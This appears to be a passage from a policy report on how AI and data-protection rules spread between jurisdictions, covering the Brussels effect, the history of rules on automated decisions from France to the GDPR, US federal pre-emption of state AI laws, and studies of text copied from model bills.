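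| Inelasticity | Those under the rule cannot easily go elsewhere | Demand and supply outside the EU must also hold up when the product meets EU rules |
| Indivisibility | Firms cannot easily make a separate product for the EU | A direct comparison of the cost of one version with the cost of two |

A company can calculate whether the last condition holds. Suppose it earns €100 million a year outside the EU from its existing product. The EU version would earn €97 million there, because some customers dislike the extra checks, and would cost €2 million a year more to run, leaving €95 million. Keeping a second version for non-EU customers would cost €8 million a year, leaving €92 million, so the company would sell the EU version everywhere. If a second version cost only €3 million a year, keeping both would leave €97 million, and the company would follow the EU rule only in the EU.

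A company that stays in the EU pays the one-off cost of building the EU version whether or not it sells that version elsewhere. An expensive redesign can therefore drive a company out of the EU, but it gives a company that stays no reason to limit the redesign to the EU. A smaller cost that recurs with every customer, such as having a person review each decision, is a much better reason to do so.

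Enforcement matters too, because a company that ignores a rule at home won't apply it abroad. The AI Act allows fines on the scale of those under the EU's data protection law. But the European Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff, and most makers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance. In New York City, weak enforcement undermined a rule that relies on employers to decide whether it applies to them.

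### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast on the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They published the forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared and about two years before the Act became law. The draft placed its main duties on "high-risk" systems, an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The Commission thought these duties would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing such a system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 percent.

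They expected companies to extend some duties more readily than others:

- **More likely to spread:** risk management, record-keeping, transparency about how a system works, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies mostly meet these while building a system, and customers elsewhere may value them.
- **Likely to spread weakly:** telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at generated content. A company can switch a label on for Europe alone, unless customers come to see its absence as dishonest.
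- **Unlikely to spread:** the bans, because they remove products from the EU market and leave no European version to sell elsewhere.

Their most useful idea for AI is "early forking", which means splitting a product into separate versions early in development. If a duty affects only the last step, such as a label on the screen, a company can split its product late and cheaply. If it affects how the company trains the underlying model, the company has to split the product at the start and maintain two versions. They therefore thought that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, might spread EU duties to other countries even though the draft did not class them as high-risk.

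Nobody can test most of the forecast yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions agreed to delay them. Companies' responses so far concern general-purpose models and are mixed. In July 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Siegmann and Anderljung treated whether to leave a market as the first decision a company makes, and Meta's choice is a clear example, although the dispute was mainly about data protection. A year later Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

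The companies that signed sell broadly the same models worldwide, as expected with early forking. That is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety policies before the AI Act became law. Better evidence would be a company adopting a practice because of the Act and then using it where the Act does not apply.

Older evidence on privacy supports the theory better. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans the right both to delete their data and to move it elsewhere, as EU law requires for Europeans. The other 42 percent withheld at least one of these rights, so the de facto effect was only partial.

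It is less certain that governments will adopt a rule because companies already follow it. In theory, a multinational that already follows an EU rule will lobby for it elsewhere, so that local rivals bear the same cost. Siegmann and Anderljung found that American and Californian rules commonly spread this way, but that this had been demonstrated for only one EU rule, a scheme for environmental management. A company that follows a strict rule voluntarily may also prefer that it not become law, to remain free to stop.

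### A medical device, a hiring tool and a credit model

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that EU rules would shape products sold elsewhere in the case of AI medical devices. A manufacturer that made a separate European version would have to test both versions, keep two sets of evidence and track faults in each. In the United States, significant changes to a device can also lead to a new review by the Food and Drug Administration, which is another reason to settle on one design early. Once a manufacturer has better test data and automatic logs for one market, using them in a second costs little more. The effect depends on the EU requiring something that device law elsewhere does not, and it would not extend to registering products with European authorities or reporting faults to them.

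Some duties for hiring tools fall on the company that sells the software, and others on the employer that uses it. The seller's duties could spread, because it is simpler to build record-keeping and a screen for human reviewers into the software for every customer. Siegmann and Anderljung called the effect plausible here, depending on how regional the industry is and whether customers see EU compliance as a mark of quality. The employer's duties are much less likely to spread, because a notice to applicants or a published audit applies to jobs in one place. An employer that can switch its software off by location can also easily follow a strict rule without changing anything else, which is roughly what one company did in New York.

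Credit models are the least likely of the three to spread a rule abroad. Lenders usually build them for one country, using its credit records and following its lending laws, so a separate European version adds no duplication. Siegmann and Anderljung listed the financial sector among the largely regional uses where they expected no de facto effect. This could change if lenders in many countries bought the same scoring system or built their own on the same general-purpose model. A bank with branches in several countries might also apply one set of checks to all its models, which would spread its procedures abroad even though the models stayed separate.

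## Coercion: data protection law abroad and federal pre-emption in the United States

A government may copy a rule, or give one up, because a stronger government leaves it little choice. The stronger government can issue a command, attach a condition to something the other wants, or bar it from legislating. European data protection law has spread by command and by condition, and its rule on automated decisions can be traced from country to country over almost fifty years. Since 2025, the US federal government has been using lawsuits, conditions on funding and proposed legal bars to try to stop state AI rules from spreading.

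### A French rule and its descendants

France passed its data protection law in January 1978, after a public outcry over a plan to link government files on citizens. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on automated processing that defined their "profile or personality". Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 let people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law applied to every sector, but the laws descended from it have mattered most in lending and employment.

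In 1995 the European Union required its member states to adopt a version of this rule, Article 15 of its data protection directive, by October 1998. France itself missed the deadline by almost six years. The directive turned the French ban into a right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision had legal or significant effects and the processing evaluated something about the person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive also added exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. It left out the stricter rule for courts, which France kept in its own law.

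The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers more automated decisions than the directive did because the processing no longer has to evaluate the person. It also adds an exception for decisions made with the person's explicit consent. When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

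| Law | Decisions covered | When the law allows them | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Judgements of behaviour based on an automated profile | Never in court; elsewhere if the profile is not the sole basis | The information and reasoning used |
| EU directive, 1995, Article 15 | Solely automated evaluations with legal or significant effects | For a contract, or where a law authorises them | The logic involved, and usually a chance to respond to a refusal |
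| Argentina, 2000, Article 20 | Court and administrative judgements of behaviour | If the profile is not the sole basis | Nullity of an unlawful decision |
| South Africa, 2013, section 71 | Solely automated profiles with legal or substantial effects | For a contract, or under a law or code of conduct | A chance to respond to a refusal, with information on the logic |
| GDPR, 2016, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | If necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or with explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a way to contest |
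| Brazil, 2018, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect the person's interests | In general | A review, and the criteria and procedures used |

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and no employee looks at the application. Under the French law of 1978, the refusal would have been unlawful if the software's score counted as a profile of the applicant's behaviour. Under the 1995 directive and South Africa's section 71, the bank could refuse the loan this way as long as the applicant had a chance to respond. Under the GDPR, the bank must show that automation was necessary for the contract or that the applicant consented, and a person must reconsider the case on request. Argentina's article does not help the applicant, because it covers only courts and public bodies.

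Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets an applicant ask for a review of an automated decision, but another program may carry it out. The law originally required review by a natural person. A presidential measure removed that requirement before the law took effect, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it in 2019. The remaining right resembles one that Brazil had already given borrowers in a 2011 law on credit records, so part of the article may have come from a domestic rule for one sector. Unlike the European text, the Brazilian law also lets the data protection authority audit a system for discrimination if a company refuses to explain a decision because of trade secrets.

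South Africa's section follows the 1995 directive closely and repeats its examples of work performance, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Parliament passed it in 2013, while the GDPR was still a draft, so it lacks the GDPR's consent exception and right to human intervention. It improves on the directive by requiring companies to give enough information about the system's logic for the person to respond.

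Most of these versions share a weakness with New York City's hiring audit law, which employers can avoid by giving their software less weight. A rule on "solely" automated decisions stops applying once a person plays a real part, so companies have an incentive to exaggerate human involvement. European courts have made this harder. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of some drivers as automated because the human role was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. These rulings do not automatically apply in countries that copied the article, and South Africa's courts are free to interpret "solely" differently.

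### How an adequacy decision works

An adequacy decision is an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The European Commission examines the country's privacy law, its limits on government access to data, its treaty commitments and whether it has an effective independent regulator. Under a test the Court of Justice set in 2015, the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission then obtains an opinion from the EU's national data protection regulators and the approval of a committee of member states. Once it adopts the decision, a company in Germany can send customer records to that country much as it would to France. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend it.

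A country without an adequacy decision has broken no law and has no obligation to the EU. European companies can still send data there, usually by signing standard contract clauses written by the Commission, but they must check whether local law would undermine the contract. Companies bear the cost of each arrangement, and the country's government can decide that sparing them this cost is not worth a new law. Member states, by contrast, had to implement the 1995 directive and could be taken to the Court of Justice if they did not. A country whose firms process a lot of European data may nevertheless feel little difference between needing an adequacy decision and being legally required to change its law.

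The evidence that coercion spread data protection law in general is strong by Simmons and colleagues' test, because the EU publishes its criteria and offers something valuable in return. The evidence is much weaker for the rule on automated decisions. European regulators' guidance on adequacy lists limits on such decisions among the things to look for, but the Commission has been flexible about them.

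Japan obtained its adequacy decision in 2019 without any general rule on automated decisions. The Commission accepted that Japanese companies acting alone would make few such decisions about Europeans, and pointed to sector rules in Japan, including banking guidance under which lenders explain why they refused a loan. Adverse decision notices in one sector thus partly substituted for a general right. South Korea received its adequacy decision in December 2021 and in 2023 enacted a right to refuse fully automated decisions or seek an explanation of them. The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025 to allow most solely automated decisions if safeguards are in place, and the Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decision that December.

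The rule has also reached China, which has no realistic prospect of an EU adequacy decision. China's 2021 personal information law lets people refuse important decisions that a company makes only by automated means. India's 2023 data protection law contains no such right. These few cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the EU's condition did more to spread data protection laws and regulators than to spread this particular clause.

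### How many countries have followed, and why

Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*, the longest-running count. That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The International Association of Privacy Professionals counts 144 countries in Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, which includes only comprehensive laws. This may explain much of the gap.

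The number of countries adopting their first data protection law each year has fallen slightly since the 2010s. Greenleaf and Bertil Cottier earlier counted 62 in that decade, or 6.2 a year, and the GDPR applied for less than two years of it. The rate since 2020 is above the 52-year average, but that comparison is misleading as evidence of a GDPR effect because few countries legislated in the early decades.

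A hazard model would measure adoptions against only the countries that still lacked a law. If 200 countries could adopt, about 120 lacked a law at the start of the 2010s and about 58 at the end, so 6.2 adoptions a year was roughly 7 percent of those remaining. Since 2020 an average of about 43 have remained, and 5.4 adoptions a year is about 12 to 13 percent of them. On this measure the pressure to adopt rose, but the size of the rise depends on the assumed total, and the calculation cannot show where the pressure came from.

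Separating the possible causes would require a model like the one Shipan and Volden built for smoking laws, with separate variables for dependence on European data and trade, membership of treaties such as the Council of Europe's data protection convention, and adoption by countries with the same language or legal tradition. These variables overlap considerably. Morocco, for example, trades heavily with the EU, has joined the convention and has a legal system shaped by France. A model with only one of the variables would attribute the effects of the others to it, as happened with learning and imitation in the smoking data.

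The wording of a law can help separate some of these influences. Morocco's 2009 data protection law contains the French rule that a court may not base a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing of this kind. The EU directive had no such rule, so the rule most likely came from French law, probably because of a shared legal tradition. Argentina's article on automated decisions uses an older French phrase, a definition of the person's "profile or personality", which is also missing from the directive. The article also leaves out the private firms that the directive covered. A researcher would probably miss these differences by looking only at the dates and attribute the law to EU pressure, because Argentina obtained an adequacy decision in 2003, three years after passing it.

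CEPA, a think tank that maps laws modelled on the GDPR, says these laws have spread because many countries share Europe's concerns and want data to keep flowing. Only the second reason involves coercion. The pressure is greatest on countries that want to join the EU. Albania, a candidate for membership, replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 with one that expressly states its alignment with the GDPR.

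Albania already had a data protection law, so it doesn't add to the number of countries with one. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025), the ninth edition of a survey published every two years, found that 12 more countries gained such laws in 2023 and 2024, but concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. A study that records only each country's first law will therefore miss much of the EU's current influence.

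### Enforcement after adoption

Many countries passed a data protection law years before anyone could enforce it. South Africa passed its act in 2013, but the main provisions took effect only in July 2020, and companies had another year to comply. The regulator fined the country's justice department 5 million rand in July 2023, its first fine. The Philippines passed a law in 2012 and set up its privacy commission in 2016. Thailand's 2019 law took full effect in 2022 after two postponements.

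Brazil's authority also issued its first fine in July 2023, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), against a small telemarketing company. None of these first fines concerned automated decisions, and rejected applicants may never notice that a decision was automated. Such cases are uncommon even in Europe. In one, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 after software refused credit card applications and the company failed to explain the refusals properly.

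The adequacy process lets the EU examine enforcement abroad, because the Commission assesses whether a regulator functions as well as whether the law provides for one. Countries that copy a foreign law unprompted face no such check. But the check is strictest before the decision. When the Commission reviewed eleven older decisions in January 2024, including Argentina's, it kept all of them. The Court of Justice struck down two arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, in cases that followed complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems.

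Most countries with a data protection law have never received an adequacy decision. Outside the EU and its closest partners, fewer than 20 countries and territories hold one, and Brazil joined them only in January 2026, more than seven years after passing its law. For the others, the EU's condition can encourage a government to legislate but gives it little reason to fund a regulator if it has no serious prospect of approval.

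### Washington's pressure on state AI laws

American federal policy has mostly used coercion to stop AI rules from spreading. The most direct method is pre-emption. In Shipan and Volden's data, it cut the odds of a new city smoking rule by 94 percent. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The ban would have covered most of the sector-specific rules in force, including hiring audits and limits on insurers. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1.

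A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the executive order that Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025 relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also asked for a proposal for a national law that would spare state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and governments' own purchases of AI, but it did not ask for hiring, lending or insurance rules to be spared. It criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name.

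The AI company xAI sued Colorado over that act on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) links the intervention to the December order and to the administration's legislative framework of March 2026.

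The federal government objects to the act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act required companies to watch for unequal results and correct them, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. According to the federal complaint, companies that face liability for disparities will adjust their systems to remove them, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the Justice Department's view, this makes the state responsible for discrimination by race and sex. The Justice Department (2026) described the act as covering software for mortgage lending, student admissions and selecting job candidates. Its objection concerns how AI is used in particular sectors, not the risks of very powerful models.

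If courts accepted the equal protection argument, it could affect sector-specific rules well beyond Colorado. Illinois makes employers liable when AI has a discriminatory effect in hiring, which gives them much the same incentive to adjust results. It is less clear whether the argument would apply to New York City's audit law, because employers must measure and publish disparities but need not correct them. The argument would not apply to a notice to applicants or an insurance requirement for driverless cars, though a company might challenge a compulsory notice under the First Amendment as compelled speech.

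No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April the judge handling the schedule granted a request that Colorado did not oppose. The order bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its detailed regulations. The order is not limited to xAI, and it also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. As of mid-November, the only later docket entry concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

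Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026), 20 days after the federal government intervened. The timing fits coercion, but the state had already postponed the act in August 2025, before the executive order, and companies had been lobbying against it since 2024. Federal pressure probably strengthened an existing push to retreat from the act. xAI may have to rewrite its complaint to fit the replacement.

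xAI did less well in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on software that makes realistic nude images of real people. It requested an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect. The court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Colorado agreed to wait, but the Minnesota ruling shows that a lawsuit alone doesn't suspend a state law. The ruling does little to settle whether such bans are constitutional.

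### Rules on building models and rules on using them

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do, and its proposals in 2026 have been narrower than the 2025 ban. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would pre-empt for three years state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. It would not affect laws of general application, common law claims such as product liability, or laws on the use or deployment of AI.

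Most of the rules in the earlier sections would survive this test. New York City regulates employers that use a hiring tool, and states regulate the operation of driverless cars. A bill proposed in New Jersey on selling hiring tools without an audit also looks safe, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists "distribution" and "offering" among the activities that states could still regulate. A state rule on what data a developer may use to train a credit-scoring model would be at much greater risk of pre-emption.

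The line between regulating AI development and regulating its use is less clear than those examples suggest. Trahan's office says the draft would pre-empt part of a California law that makes large AI companies watermark generated images, audio and video. A watermark appears when someone uses the product, but the company has to build that ability into its system first. The same is true of many sector duties. If a state required hiring software to record how it reached each score, a vendor could argue that this too regulates development. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's opponents made a related complaint that the clause would reach further in practice than its sponsors said.

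The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 21 July, is narrower. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk or incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill expressly preserves state regulation of those who deploy and use AI. It defines a catastrophic risk by events such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Its higher tier of duties applies to companies with over $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A maker of software for screening résumés or reading X-rays would rarely meet these definitions.

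A third proposal, from the Senate, is harder to classify. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The draft would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases. Its duties would apply only to advanced models, but the negotiators had published no text, so the override could be as narrow as section 9 of the FRONTIER Act or as broad as the 2025 ban.

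| Federal measure | Would it reach rules on using AI in a sector? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban in the House budget bill, 2025 | Yes, most of them | The Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Yes, through lawsuits and conditions on funds | In force |
| Federal complaint against Colorado, April 2026 | Yes, where a rule makes companies prevent unequal results | No ruling |
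| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Mostly not | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No | Not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear without a text | Not enacted |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then. The federal measures now in effect are the ones that reach furthest into rules on hiring and lending, and the proposals that would exempt those rules have not yet become law.

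### The arguments over one national rule

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credit California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argue that AI's risks cross state lines and that a bipartisan law is more likely to last. Representative Scott Peters, who supported the June draft, says in a statement published by Obernolte's office that he favours uniform standards over a patchwork of fifty states' rules. Trahan's office says the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject once the courts and the technology had moved on.

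According to the sponsors' June summary, the draft would also "federalize" California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on the most advanced models, and state attorneys general could help enforce the resulting federal law. This would extend the three states' approach to the other 47 at once and then stop states from changing it. Congress would also be copying laws with almost no track record, since California's had been in force for only five months when the draft appeared.

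Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turns a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". He said that state lawmakers have protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". After the July revision, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, to the pre-emption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

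Not all the critics oppose federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would pre-empt so many state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international approaches up to June 2026, describes the states as laboratories trying different approaches, and finds that they disagree on key definitions and scope. Supporters of a single rule want to remove these differences.

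The argument for a single national rule is strongest for duties on how a company trains a general-purpose model. To comply in only one state, the company would have to split the product early, with the costs that Siegmann and Anderljung describe. One strict state can therefore set the terms for everyone, including people who had no vote there. The argument is much weaker for a notice to job applicants in Illinois or a check on an insurer in Colorado, because a company can follow such a rule in one state without changing what it does elsewhere. Differences between state rules of this kind mostly add paperwork, and they make it possible to compare results, provided that somebody collects them.

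The proposals in Congress roughly follow this line, which could lead states to write more sector-specific rules. If a federal law barred states from regulating model development but not use, those rules would be the main option left to legislators who wanted to act on AI. The threat of pre-emption can also prompt new rules, as it did in North Carolina, where localities hurried to pass smoking rules before the state's bar took effect. The lawsuit against Colorado discourages new rules, but only those that hold companies responsible for unequal results. A legislature that wanted to avoid a federal challenge would therefore do best to copy a notice requirement, which is also the kind of rule that places the least burden on employers and lenders.

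## Emulation: model bills and copied text

A legislature that copies a rule often copies its wording too, and the wording stays in the public record after people have forgotten how the bill came about. Researchers who study emulation, the copying of a rule because of who adopted it, therefore look for text reuse, or wording that two bills share. They can now use software to compare thousands of bills this way, though it is much more useful for finding copied text than for learning why it was copied.

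### How software measures shared wording

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, used cosine similarity, a common method of detecting plagiarism. The software counts how often each word appears in two texts, A and B, and calculates

Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in each. The score is 1 if the texts use the same words equally often and 0 if they have no words in common.

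Suppose two bills define the hiring software they cover:

- Bill A: "A covered tool is software that assists human hiring decisions."
- Bill B: "A covered tool is software that replaces human hiring decisions."

Each definition has ten different words and they share nine, so the score is 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9. Other methods also account for word order by comparing runs of words, and these two definitions share five of their eight three-word runs. Yet bill A covers almost any screening software, while bill B covers only software that leaves people out of the decision. A third bill covering "any algorithm used when choosing workers" would be close to bill A in scope but would score 0 against it, because the two definitions have no words in common.

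Results for real laws are rarely this clear. Indiana's 2000 "safe haven" law, which lets parents hand over an infant they cannot keep, scored 71.2 out of 100 for similarity to a 1999 Texas law. Indiana copied passages directly but set a lower age limit and added protection for the parent's identity. Any two laws on the same subject share some vocabulary, so Hansen and colleagues scored each law only against the most similar earlier one.

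A high similarity score is good evidence that two bills have a common source, but a legislature may copy a text because it worked elsewhere, because a lobbyist supplied it, or because it lacked time to write its own. By the definitions used so far, only copying without regard to results is emulation. Dates help show which bill copied the other, and shared mistakes help prove that copying happened, because independent drafters are very unlikely to make the same error. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from an American Legislative Exchange Council template.

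### Model bills on AI

A model bill is a template law that an interest group, company or official body drafts for legislatures to introduce. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a joint project of Brown University and the ACLU, looked for three model bills in 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025.

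Workday, a large human resources software company, reportedly wrote and promoted one template. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The third was the Council's model act, which contains the sandbox provisions.

The software split each text into sentences of at least ten words and measured how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into another. Pham and colleagues called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80 percent or better. The definitions in bills A and B would easily meet the 80 percent threshold, even though they have opposite effects.

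Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee template. One was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, whose sponsors openly built on the template and followed it almost sentence by sentence, except in the part on data security. The other 11 were introduced in Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington State. Only four bills, all from other states, resembled the Council's act.

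Workday's text appeared in bills in six or seven states, depending on the method of counting. A later summary, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), lists seven state bills, six identified by the news outlet The Record and one from Oklahoma. The original study's chart shows nine bills above the threshold, in six states. One of The Record's six, from Connecticut, fell below it.

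It is less clear that legislators took the text from Workday. The template became public in March 2024, but three of the matching bills date from 2023. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that those bills may have shaped the template, or that legislators may have seen the template privately before its release. The same doubt applies to the Lawyers' Committee, since four of its twelve matches date from 2023 and the committee did not publish its text until that December. The researchers compared only the latest version of each bill, so some sponsors may have added the matching text after introducing their bills.

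Bills resembling Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates contributed. This is plausible, but there are too few bills to test it.

### Why copying can be both common and rare

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference study of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, seems to contradict this. It found copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, which appears to use the same bills, found that much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, because legislators reintroduce failed bills in the next session or file duplicates in the same session to signal support.

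The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Pham and colleagues searched for particular templates and found 25 matching bills in all, or 1.4 percent of the total. If seven bills in a set of 600 shared a template, they would form 21 matching pairs out of 179,700, or about one in 8,600, so a researcher who compared every bill with every other would correctly describe matches as rare.

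Copying is also concentrated by subject. Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 state AI bills and found that one in four only set up task forces, studies or reports, which have little need for a template. Pham and colleagues grouped 319 bills under consumer protection, a category that includes audits, notices and impact assessments. If every bill matching the Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates belongs in that category, the matches make up 6.6 percent of it. That is still a small share, though it excludes copying from other sources.

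Copying only a definition can affect what a law covers. Maryland's hiring law took two definitions from a Washington State bill, and those definitions may exclude the interview software that prompted concern.

### Which governments copy more

Hansen and colleagues examined nearly 400 enacted bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures, with fewer staff and shorter sessions, copied more of their text. With other factors held constant, their model predicts a similarity score about 21 points lower in California, the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, the least. With a different index of professionalism, the gap is 14 points.

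The most likely reason is staff. An extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score about 5 points lower. But the data were not normally distributed, and the result lost statistical significance when the researchers used a method that did not assume they were. The link between professionalism and copying is therefore better supported than staffing as the explanation for it. The 12 policies all spread, so they may not represent the many that did not.

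More recent evidence comes from state education departments' guidance on AI in schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. The guidance is not binding, so departments can copy it without a vote. Wyoming's uses a template from the nonprofit initiative TeachAI word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the template. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI.

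The departments also cited one another 61 times, mostly a few that published early, such as Oregon and Washington. Departments acknowledged taking something specific in only eight of those citations, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. States in the same region were no more likely to share sources than states far apart. The researchers also did not find that the topics covered varied with a state's partisanship. With only 36 documents, they could have missed a moderate difference, but one nonprofit's text reached states as far apart as Wyoming and West Virginia.

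### How Washington's failed privacy bill became a national template

Model text has been most successful in consumer privacy law, but the first state's law did not become the model. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. No other state passed one until 2021, when Virginia and Colorado did, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Virginia's act drew heavily on a Washington State privacy bill that never became law. Washington legislators had spent two years on the bill, and in 2019 they invited Microsoft, Amazon and Comcast to closed-door negotiations over it, Biometric Update reported. Senator Dave Marsden, the lead sponsor in Virginia, told Government Technology that his state's bill drew on "a little bit of California, a lot from the state of Washington". He also said that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft, according to The Next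 Web (2022). Both chambers passed versions on 5 February 2021, 16 days after the bill was introduced in the House, Inside Privacy reported.

Microsoft and Amazon testified in favour of Virginia's consumer privacy bill, which the EFF, a digital rights group, opposed as too weak. Amazon's involvement is unusually well documented because the sponsor confirmed it, but that does not mean the company wrote the final law. *Virginia Poised to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (Libin, Marmor and Reynolds, 2021) traced the bill's concepts to California, the EU and Washington State and concluded that it was "not a copycat" of any of them.

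The *Data Privacy Report* (2023) from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, calls the Virginia bill the industry's preferred template. It also says that lobbyists overwhelmed small, part-time legislatures in Alaska and Utah. This fits the finding on less professional legislatures, but Issue One chose its seven case studies to show how lobbying works.

LexisNexis reported that 23 states had comprehensive privacy laws by 29 June 2026, on the IAPP's count. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes most state laws as following a similar model. California's differs, so at most 22 states use the structure that Washington drafted and Virginia enacted. A smaller group also stays close to Virginia's provisions, including Indiana, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas, Nebraska and Rhode Island, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope*. In 2023, the IAPP had already noted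 that nearly all states shared the structure but adjusted how much protection it gave.

Many state privacy laws let consumers opt out of automated profiling used for important decisions, which makes that right one of the most widely copied American rules on AI. But Virginia's act exempts banks and hospitals that federal privacy laws cover, and its definition of a consumer leaves out job applicants and employees. Many states that followed Virginia kept some or all of these exemptions, so the right barely reaches medicine, finance or hiring.

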